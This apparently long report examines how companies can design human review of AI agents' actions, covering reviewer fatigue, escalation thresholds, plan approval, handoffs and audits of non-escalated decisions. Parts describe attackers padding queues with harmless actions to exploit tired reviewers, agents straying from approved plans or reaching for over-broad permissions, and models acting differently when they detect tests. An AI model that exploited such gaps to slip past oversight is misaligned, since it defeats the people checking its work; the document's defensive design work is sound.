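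Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated reviewers who tire, using 125 mostly difficult actions by a coding agent. The simulation assumed that a reviewer makes no mistakes on the first 25 escalations and that reliability then falls by two percentage points with each escalation, to a minimum of 20%. Escalating every action let 57% of the dangerous ones through, while escalating 64% of actions let 42% through. When the reviewer could handle 50 escalations before tiring, escalating every action let 39% of the dangerous ones through, and the best escalation rate, 72%, let 22% through.

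An attacker could exploit this by hiding a malicious action behind harmless ones. With the 25-escalation limit and a trigger that escalated 88% of routine actions, 50 harmless actions gave the malicious one a 40% chance of approval. With a trigger that escalated only 26% of routine actions, the chance stayed at zero until the attacker had added about 100. These results follow from the fatigue Turan assumed, and nobody has yet shown that real reviewers tire this way.

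### Whether agents erode the skills that review needs

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who hand work to an agent get less practice at it, and over time they lose the knowledge they need to notice the agent's mistakes. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation: the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails. The cases where a human matters most are often the rare or difficult ones, which require the most skill.

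They add that training could make the problem worse. Developers may treat a user's approval as a sign that the agent did well. If tired reviewers tend to approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, training on those approvals will favour such summaries, which make careful review even less likely. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, similarly warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue rather than what users want.

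The evidence for lasting damage is weaker than the evidence for lapses of attention. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on people losing skills after long use of automation, developers' accounts of feeling distant from the code they review, and a study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Writing an essay differs from reviewing an agent's work, and people can misjudge their own skills. The paper presents no study that followed the same reviewers for months and measured how many errors they caught, and it describes the training loop only as a possibility.

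Some failures that look like lost skill have other causes, so retraining would not fix them. The testers' catch rate fell within a single session, too quickly for them to have forgotten how to recognise a dangerous command. The radiologists who missed 30% of the cancers could still find most of them when cancer was common.

Mitchell and colleagues answer several objections. One is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks for permission to act partway through a long plan. Another is that agents could explain themselves better. They agree that this would help, but add that reading explanations takes attention and that a wrong explanation can increase trust. A third is that well-aligned agents will need no oversight. They reply that nobody has shown this and that regulations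 require oversight now.

Their argument is strongest for people who are new to a job. If an agent handles all the routine claims, a new clerk may never see enough of them to recognise an unusual one. Scientific American (2026) reports a similar warning about programmers, accountants and lawyers who lack hands-on experience. The argument applies less to a reviewer who decides each escalated case from the original documents, because that person still practises the work. How much skill reviewers lose probably depends on whether they make decisions themselves or only approve the agent's.

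### How many decisions a day

No study establishes how many escalations a person can review well in a day. Turan says a study of real reviewers would produce the first fatigue curve for reviewing agents' actions, as far as he knows. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) also assumes a fatigue curve, based on general psychology. It mentions a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis on a day with 162 cases, compared with about 50 on a normal day, but one example cannot show where the limit lies.

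Anthropic found that people did worse in the group with 50 or more prompts than early on, but that doesn't make 50 a limit either. Their attention didn't necessarily fail at the fiftieth prompt. A permission prompt may also take seconds, while 50 five-minute reviews take more than four hours.

A cautious company could start with a limit of about 50 full decisions per reviewer per day, then adjust it after measuring how many errors its own reviewers catch. The right limit could easily be half or twice that, and it will be lower for difficult cases. In the running example, a limit of 50 would raise the number of reviewers from 6 to 9 for 438 escalations a day, and from 15 to 25 for 1,210. The ten additional reviewers in the second case would cost $4,800 a day. If an error costs $100, the team would have to catch another 48 of the 240 escalated errors to cover that cost, which would raise its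 catch rate by 20 percentage points.

Sending reviewers fewer requests may not by itself stop them from missing the ones that matter. Testers missed most of the dangerous commands even at the start of a session, and radiologists missed 30% of the test cancers in their normal work. If only one escalation in a hundred needs a human, reviewers may miss it even when they have few to review.

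## Getting more from limited human attention

A company can reduce reviewers' work without raising the escalation threshold, for example by asking them for one decision instead of eight. This is safe only if the agent handles the removed cases correctly or its mistakes are easy to correct.

### Approving a plan instead of each step

A reviewer can approve the whole plan for an eight-step task in one decision instead of approving each step separately. Reviewers may also read plans more carefully than individual steps, since Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans.

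An agent may depart from a plan after a reviewer approves it. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three open-weight models write a plan and then work through it one step at a time. Depending on the model and the kind of task, the agents completed every planned step in order in only 12% to 68% of runs. They were least likely to follow long plans. On simulated websites, Qwen3.6-35B followed 59% of plans with four or five steps but 5% of plans with more than ten. The test allowed extra actions between the planned steps, so even a run that passed could include actions a reviewer had not approved.

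An agent is sometimes right to depart from its plan. *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026) scored agents on how closely their actions followed a human's. An agent that planned everything in advance scored 58%, and one that chose each step as it went scored 82%. In one task, the agent had to switch a map to walking directions, a step its plan had left out.

It is therefore better for a reviewer to approve limits, such as "pay this supplier up to $4,000, to this account, today", than a list of steps. The payment system has to enforce those limits, and anything outside them should be escalated again. Enforcement need not make the agent less useful. When Oota and colleagues used software that held the agent to its type of plan, success rose from 36% to 44% on programming tasks and from 48% to 92% on simulated household tasks. The larger gain would be hard to reproduce with real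 payments, because the method that worked best on household tasks tried several plans and kept the best result, which an agent cannot do when each attempt moves money.

A reviewer can also approve a kind of action once and let the agent repeat it. Amazon's cloud guidance, *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, recommends limiting each standing approval to a specific command or resource, and either excluding risky actions from standing approval or asking for approval again at intervals. But according to Anthropic, by June 2026 almost half of Claude Code's active command-line users had created a standing rule for shell commands, and many of these rules allowed practically any command.

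### Undo and batching

An action needs less checking beforehand if somebody can reverse it. Suppose a review costs $5, and an error costs $10 if somebody reverses it in time and $100 if nobody notices it. If the company notices 70% of such errors in time, the average error costs $37 (0.7 × $10 + 0.3 × $100), and the escalation threshold rises from 5% to 13.5%. If it notices only 20%, the average error costs $82 and the threshold is 6.1%. Being able to reverse actions therefore saves little review time unless the company is also good at finding mistakes.

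An action can be reversible in one situation and not in another. A command that resets a programmer's files does no harm if the work is saved elsewhere, but can destroy it otherwise. Claude Code's classifier now receives information on whether there are unsaved changes before it evaluates such a command. A company can also make some actions reversible for a while by delaying them, for example by holding a payment for two hours before releasing it. Anthropic also describes a sandbox that isolates the agent's tools from real systems, but somebody has to configure it for each new capability.

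Batching also saves time. A clerk who decides thirty late-fee cases together looks up the policy once and can do them when there is little urgent work. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, describes an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, whose agent worked from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and left three proposed code changes to review in the morning. The proposals could safely wait because they had not taken effect. The engineer still checks the agent's comments on colleagues' code before they go out. The article is a customer story from Claude Code's maker and gives no error rates.

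A batch of thirty similar cases, nearly all of them fine, also encourages the reviewer to expect the next one to be fine. An "approve all" button would make this worse, because one lapse of attention could let through every error in the batch. The company should require a separate decision on each case and keep high-risk cases out of batches.

### A smaller response first

Until 2009, the university hospital in Stavanger, Norway, answered every trauma call with the same 13-person team. It then added a four-person team for patients who seemed stable but had one warning sign, such as being over 60 or having been in a car that rolled over. The same surgeon led both teams, and the small team could call in the rest.

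*Efficacy of a two-tiered trauma team activation protocol* reports that the share of severely injured patients who got no trauma team fell from 28.4% to 19.1%. Needless calls rose from 61.5% to 71.6% of all calls, but the average staff time used on each fell from 6.5 hours to 3.5. Based on the study's counts, needless calls rose from about 134 to 249 a year, while the total staff time spent on them stayed at about 870 hours. Of the 148 severely injured patients who got a team, 40 were first seen by the smaller team, so the benefit depends on how quickly that team called for help.

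The hospital returned to a single team in 2018. In *Changing from a two-tiered to a one-tiered trauma team activation protocol*, Thorsen, Narvestad and colleagues (2021) found that 30% of severely injured patients got no team after the change, compared with 15% the year before. They suggest that crews hesitated to summon 13 people for patients, many of them older people who had fallen, who would previously have got the small team. New national criteria took effect at the same time and may explain part of the rise.

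An agent can have graded responses too:

- **Notify.** The agent acts and tells a reviewer, who can reverse the action.
- **Pause.** The agent holds one action until a reviewer decides, but continues with other work.
- **Hand over.** The agent stops, and the reviewer takes over the whole case.

A cheaper human response justifies a lower escalation threshold. If a quick look costs $1 and catches half of the errors, it is worthwhile when the chance of a $100 error is above 2%. If nobody reads the notices, the agent is in effect acting alone. A reviewer who reads one must be able to turn it into a full handover, as the small trauma team could.

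### A second automated check

Some escalations need a correction rather than a human decision. In an incident at Anthropic, an agent asked to set up read-only access to billing records tried to use a role with full administrative control. A classifier caught the mismatch, and an agent can often correct that kind of mistake by choosing a narrower role. In another incident, an agent tried to publish a report on a public code-sharing site after an upload to an internal drive failed. The classifier blocked this and asked the user what to do.

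Vorwerck reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. This figure measures how much attention is saved, but not how many errors are missed. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test of an earlier version on deliberately ambiguous tasks, found a higher miss rate than Anthropic had reported, particularly because the classifier did not check file edits.

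A check that removes cases from the reviewers' queue needs to be very accurate. Suppose it clears 100 needless escalations a day, plus 10 that did need a human. At $5 per review, skipping all 110 saves $550. But if reviewers would have corrected six of those ten errors, at $100 each, the company loses $600. If the check wrongly cleared only five cases, and reviewers would have corrected three of them, the company would save $525 and lose $300.

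AWS advises companies to sort cases by risk with fixed rules rather than with a language model that reads the same material as the agent. A forged letter that causes the agent to make a wrong decision could also cause the model to rate the case as low-risk.

### The MASAI trial: dividing reading by risk

The best trial evidence for using machine scores to direct human attention comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to either this standard method or one that used AI software to score each mammogram's risk from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the mammograms that scored 10, and one read the rest. The software also marked suspicious areas on images that scored 8 or more.

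*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports 61,248 readings with the software and 109,692 without it, or 44.2% fewer with the software. Radiologists found 338 cancers with the software and 262 without it, and the false-positive rate was almost the same.

The trial's main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the counts as 82 and 93. The researchers set out to show that AI support would increase the rate by no more than 20%. The results are compatible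 with 35% fewer to 18% more interval cancers, so AI support met that standard, but the trial does not establish that it reduces them. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

The score concentrated most of the cancers in a small part of the workload. In an earlier analysis of about 40,000 women in the software group, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues report in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* that 2,875 mammograms scored 10, and that these contained 208 of the 244 cancers the radiologists found. The radiologists read these mammograms in a separate high-risk list, and knew which list they were reading. There were 72 cancers per 1,000 women on the high-risk list and 1 per 1,000 on the other. The researchers expected radiologists who knew this to miss fewer cancers on the high-risk list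 and raise fewer false alarms on the other. For the same reason, a company could list its few risky payments separately from hundreds of routine ones. The trial cannot show how much the separate lists helped, because the radiologists also had the software's marks.

In MASAI, a radiologist still read every mammogram, so its results support removing the second reader from low-risk cases, but not the first. A company that has two people approve every large payment could likewise keep both for the riskiest tenth and use one for the rest. By contrast, when the example agent escalates 438 of its 10,000 daily decisions, no human looks at the other 9,562.

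The people and the work also differ. Fourteen of the 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience in breast imaging, and 12 read at least 5,000 cases a year. They answered the same question each time from the original image, while an agent's reviewers may face many kinds of decision and see only the agent's summary. Tumours also don't adapt to get past the software, as fraudsters do. The radiologists all worked at one centre with one AI system, so even other screening programmes may get different results.

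### Sending fewer cases to a tired reviewer

Fatigue-aware assignment accounts for how much work a reviewer has already done. Zhang and colleagues developed a method that assigns each case to a person or an AI system based on the case itself and the number of cases the person has handled in the session. The method learns by trial and error, within a limit on the share of cases that people receive, and sends the person fewer cases as they tire.

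The researchers tested the method on four sets of images, including tissue samples and everyday objects, in sessions of 100 or 200 images with simulated human reviewers. Each reviewer's accuracy rose briefly, then fell, slowly at first and then faster, before levelling off. The method was more accurate than four existing ones that ignore fatigue. Its average advantage over the best of them, across every way of dividing the work between person and AI, was 3.0 percentage points on one set of images and 0.9 to 1.5 on the others. On the set with the largest gain, the advantage was 4 to 5 points when the simulated reviewers tired quickly and about 1 to 2.5 when they hardly tired.

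One test used a fatigue pattern from real radiologists, whose rate of correctly recalling patients for further checks had fallen from 78% to 66% over 100 consecutive readings. The method again outperformed the alternatives, but the reviewers were still simulated. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that people tire in different ways and that hard cases are more tiring than easy ones, but their model treats every case as equally tiring. It also assumes no recovery during a session, so it cannot be used to estimate how much a break would help.

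The cost-ratio rule gives a similar result. Suppose a reviewer catches 60% of errors in the morning and 40% in the afternoon. For a case with a 10% chance of a $100 error, a $5 review prevents $6 of expected loss in the morning and $4 in the afternoon, so it is worth doing only in the morning. But the agent is no better at the case in the afternoon, so the company should hold the case or send it to a fresh reviewer, if it can, before letting the agent decide. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers to protect their attention, which a company can do without modeling fatigue.

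### What to put in a handoff

A reviewer who sees only "Approve payment of $4,000?" has little information to judge the request by. AWS recommends also showing the agent's reasoning, the data it used and the likely consequences, with the key factors highlighted. Too much material is also a problem, because nobody can read a full log in five minutes. But a summary can't replace the original documents, because the agent may have misread them.

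I-PASS is a standard format for handing over patients between hospital doctors. The doctor going off duty states how ill the patient is, summarises the case, lists what needs doing and explains what might go wrong. The doctor taking over then repeats the main points. Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program*, found that medical errors fell by 23% after nine North American hospitals introduced it for junior doctors treating children. Handovers took about as long as before. The study had no separate control group, and the hospitals introduced training along with the format, so the format alone may not explain the improvement.

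For the misread death certificate, a good handoff would contain, in this order:

1. The decision and its deadline: whether to waive a $60 late fee by 5 p.m. on Friday.
2. The reason for the escalation: two programs read different dates on the certificate.
3. The original scan and the account record, opened at the relevant place.
4. What the agent has already done, and whether anyone can reverse it.
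5. What will happen if the reviewer approves, refuses or doesn't answer.
6. The agent's recommendation.

The recommendation comes last to limit anchoring. In MASAI, radiologists also read each image before seeing the software's marks, although they knew the software's risk score. For an irreversible action, the company could hide the recommendation until the reviewer has recorded a decision. It could also adapt the last step of I-PASS by having the reviewer type in the amount and the account number. Both take extra time, so they make little sense for a $60 fee.

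### When nobody answers

Without a time limit, an unanswered escalation can leave a case stuck indefinitely. AWS recommends passing the case to a second reviewer or a manager after a set time, and usually blocking the action if nobody responds. Blocking is a good default for payments, but as Waymo's stalled taxis showed, stopping can also do harm. A better general rule is to choose whichever option is easier to reverse. The times below are illustrative.

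| Case | First reviewer | Next | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment to new bank details | 30 minutes | Payments supervisor, 2 hours | Hold the payment |
| Refund over $500 | 2 hours | Another clerk, 1 working day | Hold the refund and tell the customer |
| Disputed late fee | End of the day | The next day's team | Suspend the fee |
| Customer reports a stolen card | 2 minutes | On-call manager, 5 minutes | Freeze the card |

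The agent acts without an answer in the last case because the bank can unfreeze a card but may not be able to recover stolen money. The company has to authorise that action in advance. In other cases, silence should never count as approval, because an attacker could then get a payment through by flooding reviewers with requests until time ran out.

The second person should not depend on the same shift or queue as the first. If each answers in time 90% of the time, independently, about 4 of 438 escalations a day go unanswered. Many more will if both are asleep or overwhelmed at the same time. An agent should also check that a reviewer is available before it starts something it cannot safely leave half done, such as moving customer records between two systems.

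### Redesigning the 438 daily escalations

When the example agent escalates 438 cases a day, 156 of them need a human and 282 don't. Reviewing them all at five minutes each takes 36.5 hours, and if reviewers catch 60% of the errors, they correct about 94. The redesign below divides the same cases among four routes. All its figures are illustrative.

| Route | Cases | Need a human | Minutes per review | Hours | Errors corrected |
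|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand over at once | 120 | 80 | 8 | 16.0 | 60 |
| Pause and review in a batch | 160 | 55 | 4 | 10.7 | 33 |
| Act, notify and check one in five | 100 | 11 | 3 | 1.0 | 1 |
| Return to the agent to correct | 58 | 10 | – | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 438 | 156 | | 27.7 | 99 |

Payments to new accounts, large refunds and deletions go immediately to a reviewer, who gets the original documents and enough time to read them. Disputed fees wait to be reviewed in a batch. The agent goes ahead with small, reversible actions, and a reviewer checks 20 of the 100. An automated check sends back cases with a simple fault, such as a missing invoice number.

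Reviewers now make 300 decisions instead of 438. Each reviewer can make at most 50 a day, so the company needs six reviewers instead of nine. It also saves 8.8 hours of review.

The higher number of corrected errors depends on the assumption that extra time and better handoffs raise the reviewers' catch rate on urgent cases from 60% to 75%. If the rate stays at 60%, the total falls to 87, below the original 94. The redesign needs a rate of about 68% to match the original total, so the company should measure the catch rate before it reduces the number of reviewers.

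It could instead use the 8.8 hours to lower the escalation threshold. That is enough time for about 106 more five-minute reviews, which would include roughly 20 more cases that need a human. Even at a 60% catch rate, reviewers would correct about 12 of those, bringing the total back to 99. Reviewers would then make about 406 decisions a day, so the company would need nine reviewers again to stay within the limit of 50 each.

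## Auditing the decisions that were not escalated

Reviewers see only the cases an agent escalates, so they can identify unnecessary escalations but not missed ones. An agent that fails to escalate many serious cases can therefore look good in the escalation log.

### What the escalation log leaves out

With its present signal, the example agent escalates 438 decisions a day. These include 156 of the 300 that need a human, so it misses the other 144. Suppose customers complain about one missed case in ten. The company then knows of the 156 cases that the agent caught and about 14 that it missed, and calculates a sensitivity of 92% (156 / 170) when the true figure is 52% (156 / 300).

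Reviewers check every case the agent escalates, but nobody checks a case it decides itself unless a customer complains. Statisticians call this verification bias, which arises when a test's result affects whether anyone checks that result.

Trauma researchers found an error of similar size in their own records. In *Deaths and high-risk trauma patients missed by standard trauma data sources*, Newgard, Fu and colleagues (2017) studied injured patients whom 44 ambulance agencies took to hospital in Oregon and Washington in 2011. They followed patients at 28 hospitals, most of which were not major trauma centres. They then recalculated the crews' accuracy using only the patients who met the standard entry criteria for a trauma registry. These criteria cover people who were admitted to, transferred from or died at a major trauma centre.

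| | All injured patients | Registry patients only |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths in hospital | 520 | 197 |
| Severely injured | 1,745 | 1,061 |
| Crews' sensitivity | 66.2% | 93.4% |
| Crews' specificity | 87.8% | 36.4% |

The crews had failed to identify a third of the severely injured, although they almost met the 95% target when judged only by patients in the registry. Patients whom crews don't flag tend to go to other hospitals, where the registry criteria exclude them. Of the people whose deaths the registry would have missed, 94% had gone to such hospitals. Their average age was 78, most had fallen, and only 7% had met any of the crews' triage criteria. The registry data also underestimated specificity because they left out thousands of people with minor injuries whom crews had correctly taken elsewhere.

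Records of all hospital admissions are less detailed than a registry, but they gave a sensitivity estimate of 63.6%, which was much closer to the true value. A company may likewise learn more from a simple record of every reversed payment and repeated complaint across all decisions than from a detailed log of escalations.

### How little a clean sample proves

The direct remedy is to read a random sample of the non-escalated decisions. Suppose the company has improved the agent's signal enough to meet both limits, so that it escalates 438 cases a day and misses 15. Nobody sees the other 9,562 decisions, and about 0.16% of them are misses.

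An auditor reads 1,000 of these decisions and finds no misses. If the agent missed a share p of them, the chance of such a clean sample would be (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. That chance falls below 5% once p exceeds about 0.3%, so the company can be 95% confident that the miss rate is no higher. This gives a shortcut known as the rule of three. If a sample of n cases contains no misses,

highest plausible miss rate ≈ 3 / n

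But 0.3% of 9,562 is 29 misses a day, nearly twice the 15 that the target allows. With 285 cases caught, sensitivity could be as low as 91%.

To rule out more than 15 misses a day, the company would have to review a sample of about 1,900 decisions and find no misses. An agent that just met the target would pass this test one time in twenty. Even if the agent missed only 10 cases a day, the company would need about 16,000 reviews for an even chance of showing that it met the target. At five minutes each, those reviews would take more than 1,300 hours and cost $80,000.

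A bad agent is much easier to detect. With 144 misses a day, a sample of 1,000 would contain about 15 misses. A modest audit can therefore show that an agent is far off target, but not that it meets the target.

Auditors' mistakes also matter more when misses are rare. If auditors wrongly count 1% of good decisions as misses, a sample of 1,000 will produce about ten false misses alongside one or two real ones. A second person should therefore read every apparent miss without knowing what the first concluded. This removes most of the false misses but does not recover real ones the first auditor overlooked, so if auditors overlook 40% of misses, the estimate will be 40% too low.

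### Audit quotas in telephone and hospital triage

Emergency call centres often review a small share of their calls. Priority Dispatch's *National Q*, a commercial review service, typically reviews a random 1% to 3% of a centre's calls, or 25 a week. Ohio Administrative Code's *Rule 5507-1-20* requires a review of at least 2% of the calls in which medical instructions before the ambulance arrived "were or should have been provided", drawn from all shifts. The rule sensibly covers omissions, but a centre can only find them by listening to some calls in which the dispatcher gave no instructions. Texas A&M EMS's *Dispatch Protocols* (2021) require a review of every call to the university's ambulance service.

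Some emergency departments review very few cases. Southern Health's *Triage Record Audit* (2016), a Canadian form, specifies a twice-yearly review of 20 charts at regional sites and 10 at others. Even if all 20 charts are correct, the error rate could be as high as 14%.

Ireland's health service, the HSE, reviewed many more cases. Its *National Clinical Audit of Emergency Department Triage Report 2023* (2023) describes a 5% random sample of attendances from two weeks of 2022, in which nurses had under-triaged 9% of patients and over-triaged 10%. The sample contained 2,245 cases, according to the HSE's *National Quality Improvement Framework for Emergency Department Triage (2025–2027)* (2025). Roughly 200 of those patients were under-triaged, which is enough to put the under-triage rate between about 8% and 10%. The same number of the agent's non-escalated decisions would contain three or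 four misses.

If the company adopted Ohio's 2%, it would read about 5,700 non-escalated decisions a month, which would cost almost $29,000. If the agent met the target, those decisions would include about nine misses, and the company could conclude only that the agent missed between 7 and 28 cases a day. An audit's precision depends mainly on how many misses it finds and hardly at all on the percentage of decisions it covers. A percentage quota can therefore be too small for a new agent with few cases and wasteful for a busy one.

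SECAmb's *Telephone Triage Audit and Practice Development* (2025), the policy of an English ambulance trust, sets an audit quota for each person. Staff who consistently perform well normally have three calls audited a month. New staff in their first six months, people with performance problems and those who take fewer than 200 calls a month normally have six. A call that scores below 86% fails, and the auditor grades the risk as low, medium or high. Auditors meet or talk every quarter to keep their scoring consistent. In some months, they pick calls about one condition, such as chest pain.

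A company that uses an agent can copy much of this by auditing more heavily after a change of model and by checking one kind of case in depth each month. But SECAmb learns something about each of its many call handlers from three calls per person. If one model makes all the decisions, the company has only one decision-maker to assess, and the model's rare mistakes may all be of one kind.

### Sampling risky decisions more heavily

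Auditors will find more misses if they concentrate on decisions where misses are likely. In stratified sampling, the company divides decisions into groups, reads a larger share of the riskier groups, and weights the results to represent all decisions. Newgard and colleagues used this method to avoid reading every patient's records. They divided patients by region, age, type of hospital and whether the crew had flagged them, and sampled 17,633 to represent all 53,487.

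Each reviewed case stands for the number of decisions in its group divided by the number reviewed in that group. The table applies this weighting to the agent's 286,860 non-escalated decisions in a 30-day month. The miss counts are illustrative.

| Group | Decisions | Reviewed | Each stands for | Misses found | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher risk: just below the threshold, or a large sum | 14,860 | 700 | 21.2 | 14 | 297 |
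| Medium risk: other payments and refunds | 60,000 | 700 | 85.7 | 1 | 86 |
| Routine | 212,000 | 600 | 353.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 286,860 | 2,000 | | 15 | 383 |

The estimate is 383 misses a month, or about 13 a day. Without weighting, 15 misses in 2,000 reviews would give an estimate of 72 a day, because the sample contains a disproportionate share of risky cases.

If misses are concentrated in this way, the estimate is about as precise as one from 8,000 random reviews. But the audit can't show that the routine group is safe. By the rule of three, even if all 600 routine reviews are clean, up to 0.5% of routine decisions could be misses, or 35 a day. A single miss in those 600 reviews would add 353 to the monthly estimate, nearly doubling it.

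If the company groups decisions by the agent's own risk score, the agent's confident mistakes are likely to fall into the routine group. The company should use other facts where it can, such as the amount of money or the age of the account. It can also combine routine reviews over time. After a year, 7,200 reviews without a miss would put the upper limit on routine misses at about three a day, provided that neither the agent nor its cases had changed much.

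### Starting with the cases already known

A case-cohort study combines every known serious case with a random sample of all cases. Fuller and colleagues used this design to test their ambulance checklists. Their random sample of 1,733 adults included 54 with major trauma, and they added 874 other major trauma patients from the national registry. This gave them 928 serious cases among 2,607 patients. With random sampling alone, they would have needed almost 30,000 patients to find as many.

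The researchers used all 928 serious cases to measure each checklist's sensitivity, and the random group to determine how common major trauma was. Serious cases were heavily overrepresented in the full sample, so the researchers had to weight it before calculating how many flagged patients had major trauma. They drew both parts of the sample from the same population of ambulance patients, which avoids the distortion of comparing obvious emergencies with unrelated healthy people.

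A company can use the same design to test a proposed trigger. It would run the trigger on a random sample of all decisions and on every past case known to have needed a human, including misses found through complaints or reversed payments. The results would show how many known misses the trigger would have caught and how many extra escalations it would have produced.

The result depends on how complete the list of known cases is. The researchers assumed that any patient without a registry entry did not have major trauma. That was reasonable because the registry included patients who stayed in hospital for more than 72 hours, needed critical care, moved elsewhere for specialist treatment or died. A company's list will have larger gaps because it contains nearly all the serious cases that the agent escalated but only some of those it decided itself, which again introduces verification bias.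 The known misses may also be unusual, because people are more likely to notice and report a large loss.

The company can estimate how many misses its complaint records leave out by checking how many of the misses found by its auditors appear in them. If only a tenth do, after weighting, the records contain about a tenth of all misses, and any sensitivity calculated from them is much too high.

### Automatic screens followed by case review

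An automatic screen searches the records of every decision for signs of a mistake, and a person then reads some of the cases it flags. Many screens waste reviewers' time on cases without mistakes. In *Tracking Undertriage Can Help Prevent Medical Errors*, Kusterbeck (2022) quotes Deena Berkowitz, a children's emergency doctor, as saying that fewer than 10% of cases flagged by the usual emergency-department triggers involve a medical error.

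Berkowitz and her colleagues tried a more specific sign, which was hospital admission after a nurse had given the patient a low-urgency score. This flagged 1,423 of 125,457 low-urgency patients. Pairs of nurses and doctors read 267 of those charts, taking two to ten minutes on each, and judged that 127 of the patients (48%) should have had a different score given what the nurse knew at the time. The screen cannot find a child whom the nurse scored too low and the hospital then wrongly sent home.

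The largest study of this kind, *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023), covers 5,315,176 adult visits to 21 Kaiser Permanente emergency departments in California between 2016 and 2020. Its rules compare the urgency level the nurse assigned with what happened next. The study counts how many different types of resources, such as blood tests, scans and intravenous fluids, each patient needed.

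| Level the nurse gave | Under-triaged if the patient had | Over-triaged if the patient had |
|---|---|---|
| I (most urgent) | – | Fewer than two resources and no critical treatment |
| II | Life-saving treatment within an hour | Fewer than two resources |
| III | Any critical treatment | Fewer than two resources |
| IV | Two or more resources, any listed treatment, or admission | No resources |
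| V (least urgent) | Any resource, any listed treatment, or admission | – |

The researchers refined the rules on more than 400 records. Clinicians then read another 200 without seeing the algorithm's output and agreed with it 96% of the time.

By these rules, nurses under-triaged patients in 3.3% of all visits and over-triaged them in 28.9%. Under-triage was more common among the sickest patients. Of those who needed critical treatment, nurses gave only 65.9% one of the two most urgent levels. However, Sax and colleagues classed only about a third of the under-triage, or 1.1% of all visits, as meaningful.

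Because the screen covered every visit, the researchers could compare groups and look for causes. After adjustment for other differences, Black patients had an 18.5% higher risk of under-triage than White patients, and people taking insulin or certain other diabetes drugs had a 30% higher risk. Rates also varied threefold between hospitals. A common reason for classing a visit as under-triaged was that a level III patient had needed concentrated glucose, which suggests that an automatic warning about diabetes drugs could help nurses. A company could similarly compare its agent's misses across languages, regions or types of account, but a sample that turns up 15 misses a month is too small for this.

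Because the rules use events after triage, they can count a deterioration that nobody could have predicted as a nurse's error. They also miss pain, confusion and other signs that are hard to extract from records. In *Accuracy of emergency department triage using the Emergency Severity Index*, a Brazilian study, doctors instead rescored every patient at the end of the visit and disagreed with the original score in 16,426 of 96,071 cases (17%). Checking every case avoids verification bias, but these doctors also knew how each case had turned out.

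Rules that work well overall can fail for one kind of case. Sax, Warton and colleagues (2025), in *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions*, applied the same rules to 5,929 patients with a major heart attack, a torn aorta or bleeding around the brain. They read 50 of the records and agreed with more than 95% of the labels for under-triage and correct triage, but with fewer than half of those for over-triage. Some heart attack patients had gone through the emergency department so quickly that they used few resources, so the algorithm classified them as not urgent.

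For the example agent, useful signs of a mistake include a reversed payment, a customer who contacts the company again within a week, and a second program that reads a document differently. Auditors should review some of the cases flagged by each of these screens to learn how often it is right, and should decide each case themselves before seeing the outcome. They still need the random sample to find misses that no screen flags. For example, if a man pays the wrongly charged $60 fee on his dead father's account and never mentions it again, a screen based on complaints will not catch the mistake.

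### Planted test cases

Instead of searching for rare misses, a company can create cases with known answers and insert them into the agent's normal work. Planted cases can test the agent and its reviewers separately:

- **Testing the agent.** The company submits an invoice with changed bank details, for example, and records whether any trigger escalates it.
- **Testing the reviewers.** The company puts an escalation with a wrong recommendation into the queue and records whether the reviewer corrects it.

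The mammogram study and Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands both used planted cases to test reviewers.

A planted case gives far more information than a randomly sampled decision, because every planted case needs a human and only about 3% of ordinary decisions do. If the agent escalates 285 of 300 planted cases, its sensitivity on cases like these is probably between 92% and 97%. Estimates for reviewers are less precise because their catch rate is lower. If they correct 60 of 100 planted errors, their true rate could be from 50% to 70%.

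People can plant only the mistakes they think of, so an agent may escalate every fake invoice in the test and still miss a new type of fraud. The company should base its test cases on real misses, change the details each month, and add examples from outside, such as frauds that other companies have reported. A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test, so planted cases need realistic names, histories and amounts.

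Reviewers may become more alert if they see many planted errors, and the test results would then overstate how well they normally work. At 100 a month among 13,140 escalations, the tests would make up less than 1% of the queue and should have little effect. The company should tell reviewers that it plants cases, but not which ones. It must block the resulting actions, so that no test payment reaches a real bank account, and leave the tests out of its normal statistics.

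### A monthly audit sheet

The sheet below combines these methods for the example agent. It covers a 30-day month with 300,000 decisions and 13,140 escalations. The limits are 5% for missed cases and 35% for needless escalations, and reviewers should catch at least 60% of errors. The illustrative results, given with 95% intervals, show an agent that is roughly on target.

| Measure | Cases checked | Result | Plausible range | Act if |
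|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaches of fixed rules | All 300,000, by software | 0 | – | There is any breach |
| Escalations that needed a human | 400 | 260 (65%) | 60% to 70% | Fewer than 240 did |
| Misses in the higher-risk group | 700 | 14 | 5 to 17 a day | Auditors find 21 or more |
| Misses in the medium-risk group | 700 | 1 | 0 to 16 a day | Auditors find 5 or more |
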